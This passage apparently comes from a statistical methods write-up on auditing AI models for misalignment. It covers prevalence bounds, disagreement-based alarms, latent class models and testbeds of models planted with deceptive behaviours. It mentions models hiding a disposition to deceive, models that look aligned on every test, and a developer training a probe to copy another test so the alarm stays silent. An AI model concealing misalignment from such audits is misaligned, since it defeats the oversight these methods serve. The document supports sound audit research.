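- Sensitivity can't exceed 1, and the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 − b, so w ≤ π + (1 − π)(1 − b) = 1 − b + bπ, which gives π ≥ (w + b − 1) / b.

The probe flags 24% of cases. If its sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.85, the prevalence is between 0.09 / 0.85 = 11% and 0.24 / 0.70 = 34%. If the auditor assumes only that the sensitivity is at least 0.40, the upper limit rises to 60% and the lower limit stays at 11%. Chen and colleagues show that no narrower range is possible from one yes-or-no test when only these minimum values for sensitivity and specificity are assumed.

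The other two tests can narrow the range. Suppose the behavioural test has a sensitivity of at least 0.50 and a specificity of at least 0.90, and the red-team test has at least 0.60 and 0.85. The behavioural test alone then implies a prevalence between 7% and 32%, and the red-team test alone implies one between 8% and 37%. The prevalence must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 11% and 32%.

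The full table of patterns lowers the upper limit a little further, to 30%. At a prevalence of 32%, the assumed sensitivities would require the 3,200 misaligned cases to have at least 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.8 positive results each on average, or 5,760 in total. But so few cases are positive on more than one test that no group of 3,200 cases in the table has more than 5,604 positive results.

These conclusions do not assume independent errors. When the strength of the behaviour affected all three tests, the fitted latent class model estimated a prevalence of 15% instead of the true 20%. Each test flagged as many cases as before, so the range from the three separate tests would still be 11% to 32%.

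The limits must hold for the target condition itself. In the example with 2,000 hidden cases, the true prevalence was 40%, and the probe caught only 45% of all misaligned cases. An auditor who assumed a sensitivity of at least 0.70, because the probe does that well on detectable misalignment, would report a prevalence between 11% and 34%, which excludes the true value. Assuming a minimum sensitivity of 0.40 would give a range that includes it.

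Some mistaken limits contradict the data. If the auditor believed that the probe's specificity was at least 0.98, the prevalence would have to be at least 22%. If they also believed that the behavioural test's sensitivity was at least 0.80, the prevalence could be at most 20%. No prevalence satisfies both conditions, so at least one of the beliefs must be false.

### Three language models and toxic text

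Chen and colleagues test their bounds on 1,000 responses that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had each labelled as toxic or not. Experts had also determined the correct labels, and 65.0% of the responses were toxic.

| Model | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497 to 0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391 to 0.730 |
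| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156 to 0.789 |

GPT-4 sets both ends of the combined range, 0.497 to 0.707, because it is the most accurate of the three. The full table of patterns doesn't narrow the range further here. These ranges use the measured sensitivities and specificities as the limits, which ignores sampling error. Using limits that allow for sampling error widens the combined range to between 0.468 and 0.744.

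If the researchers had stored only the number of models that flagged each response, they could have used only the average sensitivity (0.601), the average specificity (0.861) and the average share flagged, and the range would have been 0.348 to 0.731. This range is almost twice as wide because vote counts don't show which models flagged a response. For example, 25.0% of the responses were flagged only by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and 1.0% only by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Both patterns count as two votes, although the first is much stronger evidence of toxicity. For a further 28,194 responses, the researchers had only vote counts, and the same averages give a range of 0.554 to 1, so there is no useful upper limit.

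An auditor should record each test's result separately, not just that a case "failed two of three tests". But if one judge scores the same case several times with interchangeable prompts, the number of positive answers is enough. In a simulation with five prompts and a true prevalence of 0.65, Chen and colleagues assumed that the judge was right, on average, at least 70% of the time on both positive and negative items. The average number of positive answers put the prevalence between 0.383 and 0.812, and the full distribution of counts narrowed the range to 0.479 to 0.784. Neither calculation assumed that the five answers were independent.

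### A range for the probe's accuracy

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible range for the sensitivity and specificity of the test being evaluated when the reference test's accuracy is known but the two tests' errors may be related in any way.

Suppose the auditor judges the probe against the behavioural test and knows that the behavioural test has sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.95. The behavioural test flags 1,600 cases, so 2,000 must be misaligned. It catches 1,200 of these, misses 800, and raises 400 false alarms. The probe flags 1,000 of the 1,600 behavioural positives and 1,400 of the other cases.

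At worst, the 1,000 cases that both tests flagged include all 400 of the behavioural test's false alarms, and the probe misses all 800 misaligned cases that the behavioural test missed. The probe then catches 600 of the 2,000 misaligned cases, for a sensitivity of 0.30. At best, all 1,000 are misaligned and the probe also catches the other 800, for a sensitivity of 0.90. The probe's specificity is between 0.775 and 0.925. It rises with the sensitivity because the probe flags 2,400 cases in total, so each additional misaligned case among them means one fewer false alarm.

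A range of 0.30 to 0.90 is little help in deciding whether to rely on a probe, and it would be wider if the auditor knew the behavioural test's accuracy only approximately. A better reference can narrow the range considerably. In Obradović's main example, the index test is a rapid COVID-19 test and the reference is PCR. The rapid test's apparent miss rate was 8.3% in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. If PCR never gives a false positive and catches 90% of infections, the true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%, higher than both published figures. This range is narrow because the only infections in doubt are the 10% that PCR missed.

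Obradović also shows how to narrow a range by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference misses a case, the index test is more likely than not to miss it too. This is plausible for two tests that use the same kind of swab, because a swab that picked up no virus will mislead both. A probe and a behavioural test can also share errors, since subtle cases are hard for both, but the tendency can be weaker than this assumption requires. In the earlier example with blatant and subtle cases, the probe missed only 35% of the cases that the behavioural test missed. In the invented audit, making the assumption would lower the upper limit on the probe's sensitivity to 0.70, when the true value is 0.80.

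### What disagreement proves

If two tests give opposite results on a case, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share D of the cases, their error rates must therefore add up to at least D. The probe and the behavioural test disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, or 20%, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. In fact each is 88% accurate. Their error rates add up to 24% because they are also both wrong on another 200 cases, which count as errors for each test.

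This argument holds however accurate the tests are and however their errors depend on each other. If the tests shared more errors, they would disagree less often and the conclusion would be weaker but still true.

Accuracy in this sense is the share of all cases that a test gets right, which can be misleading when misalignment is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a test that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The direction of the disagreements reveals more. Only the probe flags 1,400 of the cases, and each of these is either a misaligned case that the behavioural test missed or an aligned case that the probe wrongly flagged. If the behavioural test missed less than 14% of misaligned cases and the probe wrongly flagged less than 14% of aligned ones, there would be fewer than 1,400 cases like this. So either the behavioural test's sensitivity or the probe's specificity is at most 0.86. (It is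 the behavioural test's sensitivity, which is 0.60, but the auditor can't tell this from the counts.)

### An alarm without false positives

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into an automatic check for yes-or-no classifiers. "Misaligned" here only means that a classifier is less accurate than the user requires. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to any number of labels. Corrada-Emmanuel credits an early version of its equations to *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, but says that version covers only the cases where classifiers agree.

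The user first sets a minimum accuracy for each label, which for an audit means a minimum sensitivity and specificity. This is a practical decision. *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations*, the documentation for the NTQR software package, which runs such checks, points out that logic can't determine the harms and benefits of a classifier's decisions.

The program then supposes that some number Q of the cases are misaligned and looks for a set of right and wrong results that fits the observed counts. For the probe, these equations must hold:

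correct positives + false positives = 2,400

correct positives + missed cases = Q

false positives + correct negatives = 10,000 − Q

The unknowns are non-negative whole numbers. Checking whether any values satisfy the equations and limits is a linear programming problem. The program repeats this check for every possible Q and raises an alarm if no Q would let every test meet the minimum.

Suppose the auditor requires the sensitivity and specificity of both the probe and the behavioural test to be above some minimum. If the program uses only the total number of cases each test flags, the alarm sounds for any minimum of 0.92 or more. At 0.92, the probe's 2,400 positives would require a prevalence above 17.4%, while the behavioural test's 1,600 would require one below 17.4%. If the program also uses the counts of how often the two tests agree and disagree, the alarm sounds for any minimum of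 0.86 or more, because the probe alone flagged 1,400 cases.

The alarm can't sound when every test meets the requirement, because the true results would then be one of the possibilities that the program considers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, therefore says that the alarm has no false positives. Sampling error doesn't affect this claim, which is only about the cases tested.

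His demonstration uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language-model judges. GPT-4 and a panel of its authors each decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. The panel's totals were 5, 10 and 10, and GPT-4's were 4, 18 and 3. The correct labels could be divided among the three options in 351 ways. None of these would let both graders be more than 46% accurate on every label, so at least one grader must have been no more than 46% accurate on at least one label. When Corrada-Emmanuel checked this against the votes of human experts, GPT-4 had recognised only one of the seven ties, an accuracy of 14%. The alarm had correctly detected a problem but greatly understated its severity.

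The alarm doesn't reveal which test is at fault, and it can't establish that tests which agree are right. If the probe, the behavioural test and the red team agreed on every case, they might all be perfect or all be wrong, and the alarm would not sound whatever minimum accuracy was set. A developer could also silence the alarm by training the probe to copy the behavioural test, which would not make either more accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel compares his method to a smoke alarm, which can't identify the cause of a fire and is only one part of a larger safety system.

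An alarm could also mean that the cases have no clear true status. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the human experts behind MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. He thinks researchers who create an answer key from experts' votes should report the highest accuracy the experts could have, given how often they disagree. That maximum would also be useful for transcripts that people have labelled as deceptive or honest, particularly if many of them contain role-play.

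### Bounds, alarms and fitted models compared

The toxicity data are useful for comparing the methods because the correct labels are known. The formulas for three tests with independent errors, applied to the published pattern frequencies, give a toxic share of 51% and a GPT-4 sensitivity of 0.97. They also overestimate the sensitivity of the other two models.

| Method | Main assumption | Result | True value |
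|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted latent class model | Errors are independent | 51% of responses are toxic | 65% |
| Fitted latent class model | Errors are independent | GPT-4's sensitivity is 0.97 | 0.795 |
| Bounds with cautious limits | Each model is at least as accurate as its limits | 47% to 74% of responses are toxic | 65% |
| Disagreement check | Every response has one correct label | GPT-4's and Claude-2's error rates add up to at least 39% | 65% |

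The fitted model gives the most specific answers, but they are wrong. The bounds are right, but they depend on limits that the researchers could set only because they had the correct labels. The disagreement check requires neither labels nor limits, and it correctly shows that the two models can't both be more than about 80% accurate, though it can't show that Claude-2 is much weaker than the other model.

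An auditor can run the disagreement check first, since it takes almost no extra work once every test has run on every case. If the tests disagree too much for all of them to be as accurate as the developer requires, at least one is inadequate. Otherwise the auditor has learned very little and would need limits from another source to draw a stronger conclusion. A fitted model could still give an estimate within the resulting range, but the auditor shouldn't treat that estimate as more reliable than the model's assumption about dependence.

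When a test flags few cases, the bounds on prevalence can more easily show that misalignment could be common than that it exists. If a test flags 3% of cases, the lower bound is zero unless the auditor is sure that specificity is above 0.97. The upper bound is 7.5% if the auditor knows that sensitivity is at least 0.40, and 30% if the auditor knows only that it is at least 0.10.

Bounds on sensitivity and specificity can sometimes show that training has reduced misalignment. Suppose the probe flags 24% of cases before training and 6% afterwards. If its sensitivity is at least 0.70 and its specificity at least 0.85 both times, the prevalence of misalignment was between 11% and 34% before training and is at most 9% afterwards, so it must have fallen. But if the auditor is only sure that the probe detects at least 40% of misaligned cases after training, the upper limit afterwards is 15%, and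 the prevalence may not have fallen.

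## Using models of known status to anchor and check the estimates

The obvious way to set limits on estimates of a test's accuracy is to run the test on a testbed of models with planted behaviours, such as AuditBench. If the testbed also includes clean controls, trained in the same way but without the behaviour, an auditor can count each test's hits and false alarms directly. However, these counts measure accuracy on the testbed, and the auditor wants to know how accurate the test is on production models, the ones that developers release.

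### From testbed counts to a prior

In a Bayesian analysis, the auditor chooses a prior probability distribution for each unknown rate before seeing the audit data, then uses the data to update it to a posterior. The prior for a rate is usually a beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the probe flags 32 of 40 planted models, adding the 32 detections to the first number and the 8 misses to the second gives a posterior of Beta(33, 9). Its mean is 33/42, or 0.79, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.65 and 0.89.

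Production models may be harder to test than planted ones. An auditor who worries about this can give the testbed results a quarter of their full weight, as if the probe had flagged 8 models out of 10. The prior is then Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75 and a 95% range of 0.48 to 0.94, about twice as wide as it would be at full weight.

Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the testbed results, Se³² × (1 − Se)⁸, to a power, here one quarter. A power of 0 ignores the older data and a power of 1 trusts them completely, as Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) explain in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. Choosing a value in between is harder. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions of new results:

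weight = d / (2 × N₀ × D + d)

Here d is the number of unknown rates (one, the probe's sensitivity), N₀ is the number of older cases, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two populations' results differ. With 40 planted models, the best weight is a quarter if D is 0.0375, as it would be if the probe caught 80% of planted models but only about 68% of misaligned production models. An auditor who chooses a quarter is in effect assuming a gap of roughly this size, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

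The formula also limits what a bigger testbed could contribute. At that value of D, 40 planted models are worth 10 production cases, 400 are worth 13, and no number is worth more than 13.3. The gap between planted and production models could be far larger. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on document-trained models and 31% on transcript-trained ones. If production models differed that much from planted ones, a testbed of any size would be worth less than one production case.

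Since nobody knows D, one option is to estimate the weight from the data. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that for a broad family of regression models the estimated weight shrinks to zero as the samples grow if the old and new data differ at all, and that it doesn't converge to one even when they agree. Reznik thinks the shrinking is correct, because a tiny weight on a huge sample can still add as much information as several cases, but considers the failure to reach full weight a real loss.

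A further problem in an audit is that the production cases have no labels, so the auditor can detect a conflict with the testbed only by comparing its results with the latent class estimates. In the earlier example with shared errors, the latent class model overestimated the probe's sensitivity as 0.91 when it was really 0.80. An auditor who compared that estimate with a testbed figure of 0.80 might discount an accurate testbed.

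An auditor who discounts the controls out of caution can also end up reporting less misalignment. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 4 of 40 clean controls. At full weight, the prior for its specificity is Beta(37, 5), with a mean of 0.88. At a quarter weight, it is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83, because the initial uniform distribution counts as two cases and now has more influence. If the probe flags 24% of production cases, the full-weight means imply a prevalence of 18% and the quarter-weight means imply 13%. More clean controls would reduce the effect.

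Some priors come from a stated range instead of counts. Ling and colleagues took a published range of 70% to 80% for the skin test's sensitivity and set the prior's mean at the midpoint and its standard deviation at a quarter of the range. The result, Beta(224.25, 74.75), is equivalent to test results from almost 300 patients of known status. If an auditor estimated the probe's sensitivity as "probably between 70% and 80%" and converted that range the same way, the prior would be equivalent to results from almost 300 planted models.

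### Why more audit data do not remove the prior's influence

A prior usually has less influence as data accumulate. If the auditor somehow learned that 2,000 production cases were misaligned and that the probe had caught 1,600 of them, both priors above would give a posterior mean of 0.80.

Without known statuses, this doesn't happen. Suppose the auditor has only the probe, knows that its specificity is exactly 0.90, and sees it flag 24% of production cases. All that the data can establish is that

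π = 0.14 / (Se − 0.10).

A sensitivity of 0.80 with a prevalence of 20% satisfies this, as do 0.66 with 25% and 0.45 with 40%. Testing more cases makes the estimate of the 24% more precise, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs over another.

*Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton, 2021) calls such a set of equally good solutions a ridge. One arose in data on abattoir workers, where an imperfect test for exposure to the leptospirosis bacterium left five unknowns and only three free frequencies to estimate them from. As the sample grows, the likelihood concentrates on the ridge instead of a single point, and with unlimited data the posterior is the prior restricted to the ridge.

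If the auditor starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely, then even with unlimited audit data, the 95% range for prevalence is 18% to 26% under the full-weight prior for sensitivity and 17% to 42% under the quarter-weight prior. The choice of weight therefore matters more than any further testing.

The auditor needs outside information on at least as many unknowns as the data leave undetermined. With two tests, Ling and colleagues needed two informative priors if the tests' errors were independent and four if the errors might be correlated. *Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* compares three tests that all look for worm eggs under a microscope, so its model allows errors to be correlated between every pair of tests. The model has 13 unknowns and the data supply only seven free frequencies, so the analysis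 needs outside information on at least six unknowns.

Six values are needed for a probe, a behavioural test and a red team: the sensitivity and specificity of each. A testbed can supply all six if it includes clean controls, but otherwise it supplies only the three sensitivities.

### Fitting known and unknown cases together

Instead of turning the testbed into priors test by test, the auditor can put its cases into the same likelihood as the audit's. As before, a_j and b_j are the probabilities that a misaligned and an aligned case show pattern j, and n_j is the number of production cases with that pattern. Let u_j be the number of planted models with the pattern and v_j the number of clean controls. Then, apart from a constant,

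log L = Σ n_j × log(π × a_j + (1 − π) × b_j) + Σ u_j × log a_j + Σ v_j × log b_j.

To discount the testbed, the auditor multiplies the last two sums by the chosen weight.

The formula uses the same a_j and b_j for both sets of cases, so it assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in the testbed as in production, and that the tests share errors to the same degree in both. Prevalence appears only in the first sum, because the testbed's builders decided how many models to plant.

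Zhang and Martinez fit a similar likelihood to language-model judges, but their labelled items come from the same population as the rest, so each one also contributes information about prevalence. Their method requires that, among items with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of which to label doesn't depend on the true answers or the judge's ratings. A testbed can't meet that condition, so the formula above leaves prevalence out of the testbed's terms.

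Known cases remove the mirror solution, because they show which class is which. Zhang and Martinez prove that labels make it unnecessary to assume that a judge is better than chance. Labels would also help an auditor whose behavioural test flags planted models less often than clean ones.

In their experiment, revealing the true answers for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 0.122 to 0.027 in the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, and from 0.273 to 0.040 in the other seven. They chose the labelled items so that the mix of right and wrong answers matched the whole sample, and they acknowledge that a random choice would have worked less well. The labels did not help identify which items were positive. In the 35 settings, the probability that a positive item ranked above a negative one fell from 0.81 to 0.75. If an item's own ratings are ambiguous,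 labels on other items don't resolve the ambiguity. Similarly, AI models of known status would probably help an auditor estimate how common misalignment is more than they would help identify which models are misaligned.

An auditor can use the joint fit to partly check its assumption. If the testbed is large enough to determine every a_j and b_j, prevalence is the only unknown, and three tests supply seven frequencies to estimate it from. Suppose the probe's sensitivity is 0.80 in the testbed but 0.60 in production, where the true prevalence is 20%. The probe then flags 20% of production cases, which implies a prevalence of 14%. The behavioural test and the red team each imply 20%, so the auditor can see that something has changed. The auditor would get no such warning about misaligned production models that look aligned on every test.

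With a small testbed, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean controls. In the running example, which has 40 clean controls and 40 planted models, a one-standard-error change in the false-positive rate moves the estimated prevalence by about five percentage points, while a one-standard-error change in the sensitivity moves it by about two. If planted and clean models cost the same to train, the best split for estimating prevalence from the probe is one planted model to three clean ones. With 80 models in total, this split lowers the standard error of the prevalence estimate only modestly, from 0.057 with an even split to 0.051.

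### A check with hidden labels

An auditor can also use a testbed to find out whether latent class estimates deserve any trust. They fit the latent class model to the testbed's results as if nobody knew which models were planted, and then compare the estimates with the truth. The hearing tests served as a check of this kind in medicine, and the latent class model failed it. For an alignment audit, the procedure could be as follows:

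1. Train planted models and clean controls by the same methods, and give the list of which is which to someone who runs none of the tests.
2. Fix the probe's threshold, the behavioural cut-off and the red team's budget, using other models for any tuning.
3. Write down which tests may share errors, and why.
4. Run every test on every model, with testers who know neither the models' status nor one another's results.
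5. From the unlabelled counts, calculate the latent class estimates, the composite estimates and the bounds.
6. Reveal the labels and compare.

The controls need the same kind of training as the planted models because a test may respond to the training itself. Sheshadri and colleagues made their transcript-trained models by fine-tuning on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. A suitable control might be fine-tuned on demonstrations of a harmless habit in place of the first 3,000, and then given the same training against confession. If the auditor used the original Llama model as the control, a tool that detected only fine-tuning would appear to have perfect sensitivity and specificity.

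AuditBench has no clean models in its main set of 56, but it could provide negative controls for a narrower target condition. For instance, a test for secret loyalty to a country should come out negative on the models planted with one of the other 13 behaviours. Results on those models would give the test's specificity for secret loyalty, but not for misalignment in general.

How builders confirm that a model has the intended behaviour can also bias the estimates. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had a language model score the responses. If they kept only the models that passed this behavioural test, a similar test in the audit would look more sensitive than it is. They also tuned their auditing tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in their overall success rates. A hidden-label check would need to separate the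 models used for tuning from those used to measure success more cleanly.

The next table shows possible results of the check in the invented audit, where the probe's true sensitivity is 0.80. In the last column, the probe and the behavioural test tend to miss the same misaligned cases, with an error covariance of 0.06.

| Method | Probe's sensitivity, independent errors | Probe's sensitivity, shared errors |
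|---|---|---|
| Latent class model assuming independence | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Behavioural test as the reference | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| "Behavioural test or red team" | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| "Behavioural test and red team" | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Bounds, given the behavioural test's accuracy | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.36 to 0.96 |

When the two tests share errors, the composite that requires both to be positive comes closer than the latent class model, and the behavioural test alone is about as far off in the other direction. Because the auditor knows each model's status, they can also redraw the testbed with different proportions of planted models to see how each method would do at other prevalences.

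The check needs a large sample to detect an error like this one. At 20% prevalence, it would take about 640 models for the gap between 0.91 and 0.80 to be twice its standard error. A testbed the size of AuditBench could expose only gross failures. Mixing training methods can also cause failures. If two tests both detected 85% of document-trained models and 31% of transcript-trained ones, pooling equal numbers of each would by itself create a covariance of about 0.07 between their results, so the auditor should also analyse each kind separately.

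Zhang and Martinez carried out a hidden-label check on language-model judges by comparing their own estimates with human labels. Their beta-binomial model was much more accurate for judges with a high d (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

| Judge's d | Settings | Average error in prevalence | Average error in the total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.335 | 0.620 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.120 | 0.161 |
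| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.046 | 0.105 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.101 |

The three tests in the invented audit have d's between 0.55 and 0.70, so they would fall in the third row. The comparison is loose because the table's estimates came from one judge's repeated verdicts, whereas an audit would combine different tests. Still, Zhang and Martinez point out that a small labelled sample is enough to estimate d, so an auditor could use one to check whether a latent class fit is worth attempting.

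If the method misjudges models with planted behaviour, there is little reason to trust it on models whose misalignment arose on its own. Passing this check doesn't show that the method works on production models, because the tests' errors may overlap more there, for example if those models vary more in how blatant their misbehaviour is.

### Whether known-status models make latent classes unnecessary

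An obvious objection is that an auditor who has planted models and clean controls can simply count. The probe flagged 32 of 40 planted models, so its sensitivity is about 0.80, and no latent class model is needed. If the auditor believes that the probe is equally accurate in production, one line of algebra gives the prevalence there:

π = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the auditor doesn't believe it, the testbed can't anchor a latent class model either.

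The latent class model has a partial advantage over counting results on planted models because it uses the production cases themselves. With three tests, the production data can show that accuracy has changed, as in the example where the probe implied a prevalence of 14% and the other tests 20%, and they also give a probability for each case. But to replace the testbed's sensitivity with an estimate from production, an auditor has to make an assumption about shared errors that may be no safer than assuming constant accuracy.

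For some target conditions, counting is clearly better. Zhang and Martinez discuss prediction-powered inference, which applies a classifier to every item and corrects the result using a random sample with true labels. It relies on the sample being random and needs no assumptions about how the classifier errs. They accept that such methods are preferable when a random labelled sample exists and the goal is only to estimate a rate. These methods would suit the sandbox example, where an auditor can check a random sample of episodes against the logs.

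No one can draw a random sample of production models already known to have or lack a hidden disposition to deceive, and models with a planted disposition aren't a random sample of production models. When testing for this disposition, the latent class model seems most useful for checking whether the production results look like the testbed's. If they don't, the auditor should be reluctant to use either set of accuracy figures.

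### What an audit report would have to state

Readers need to see the auditor's choices because the estimates depend so heavily on them. Medical and veterinary researchers have a guideline for reporting such choices, STARD-BLCM, which adapts the general STARD guideline for diagnostic studies to Bayesian latent class models. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), who wrote it, summarise the changes in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*. Researchers must define the target condition, explain what the tests detect, describe the latent class model and its assumptions, and justify the priors in both the main and sensitivity analyses. They note that the priors matter most when the model isn't identifiable, and cite a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies gave no evidence that anyone had checked the assumptions or the fit.

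For an alignment audit, the main entries might look like this.

| Item | Example for the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Target condition | A disposition to deceive, with a statement of what each test responds to |
| Thresholds | The probe's threshold, the behavioural cut-off and the red team's budget, all fixed before testing |
| Dependence structure | A covariance between the behavioural test and the red team, because one language model scores both |
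| Priors and sources | Beta(9, 3) for the probe's sensitivity, from 32 of 40 planted models at a quarter weight |
| Sensitivity analyses | The same fit at full weight and at a tenth, and with other pairs of tests sharing errors |
| Sample size | The number of models and episodes, and how the auditor arrived at it |

Published studies show how specific these statements can be. *Comparison of three Mycoplasma bovis antibody ELISAs on serum* allows two of its three blood tests to share errors because both use the same reagent, just as two alignment tests might use the same judge. It also compares results under four sets of priors. *Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids*, a tapeworm study, gives the exact prior distributions for every test, such as Beta(4, 1) for each specificity, and attributes them to expert opinion and earlier studies.

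A study can follow the guideline and still be unsound. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* entry warns that reporting guidelines are not tools for judging quality. Researchers also follow the guideline unevenly. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) scored 25 latent class studies against the checklist and found that they met 81% of the applicable items. But only three explained how the sample size was chosen, and seven did not test how much the results depended on the priors.

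The studies that did so generally replaced their informative priors with flat ones. If an audit has too few tests, that would show only that the data can't determine the answer, so the auditor should also try several informative priors that a sceptical reader might hold.

Gomez-Buendia and colleagues also measured how much each prior overlapped with its posterior. The median overlap was 61% for sensitivity and 30% for specificity, so the data had changed the estimates of specificity much more. An audit report could include this overlap for each rate. In the example with only the probe, the prior and posterior for sensitivity would overlap almost completely, and readers would see that the audit had added almost nothing to what the testbed had shown.
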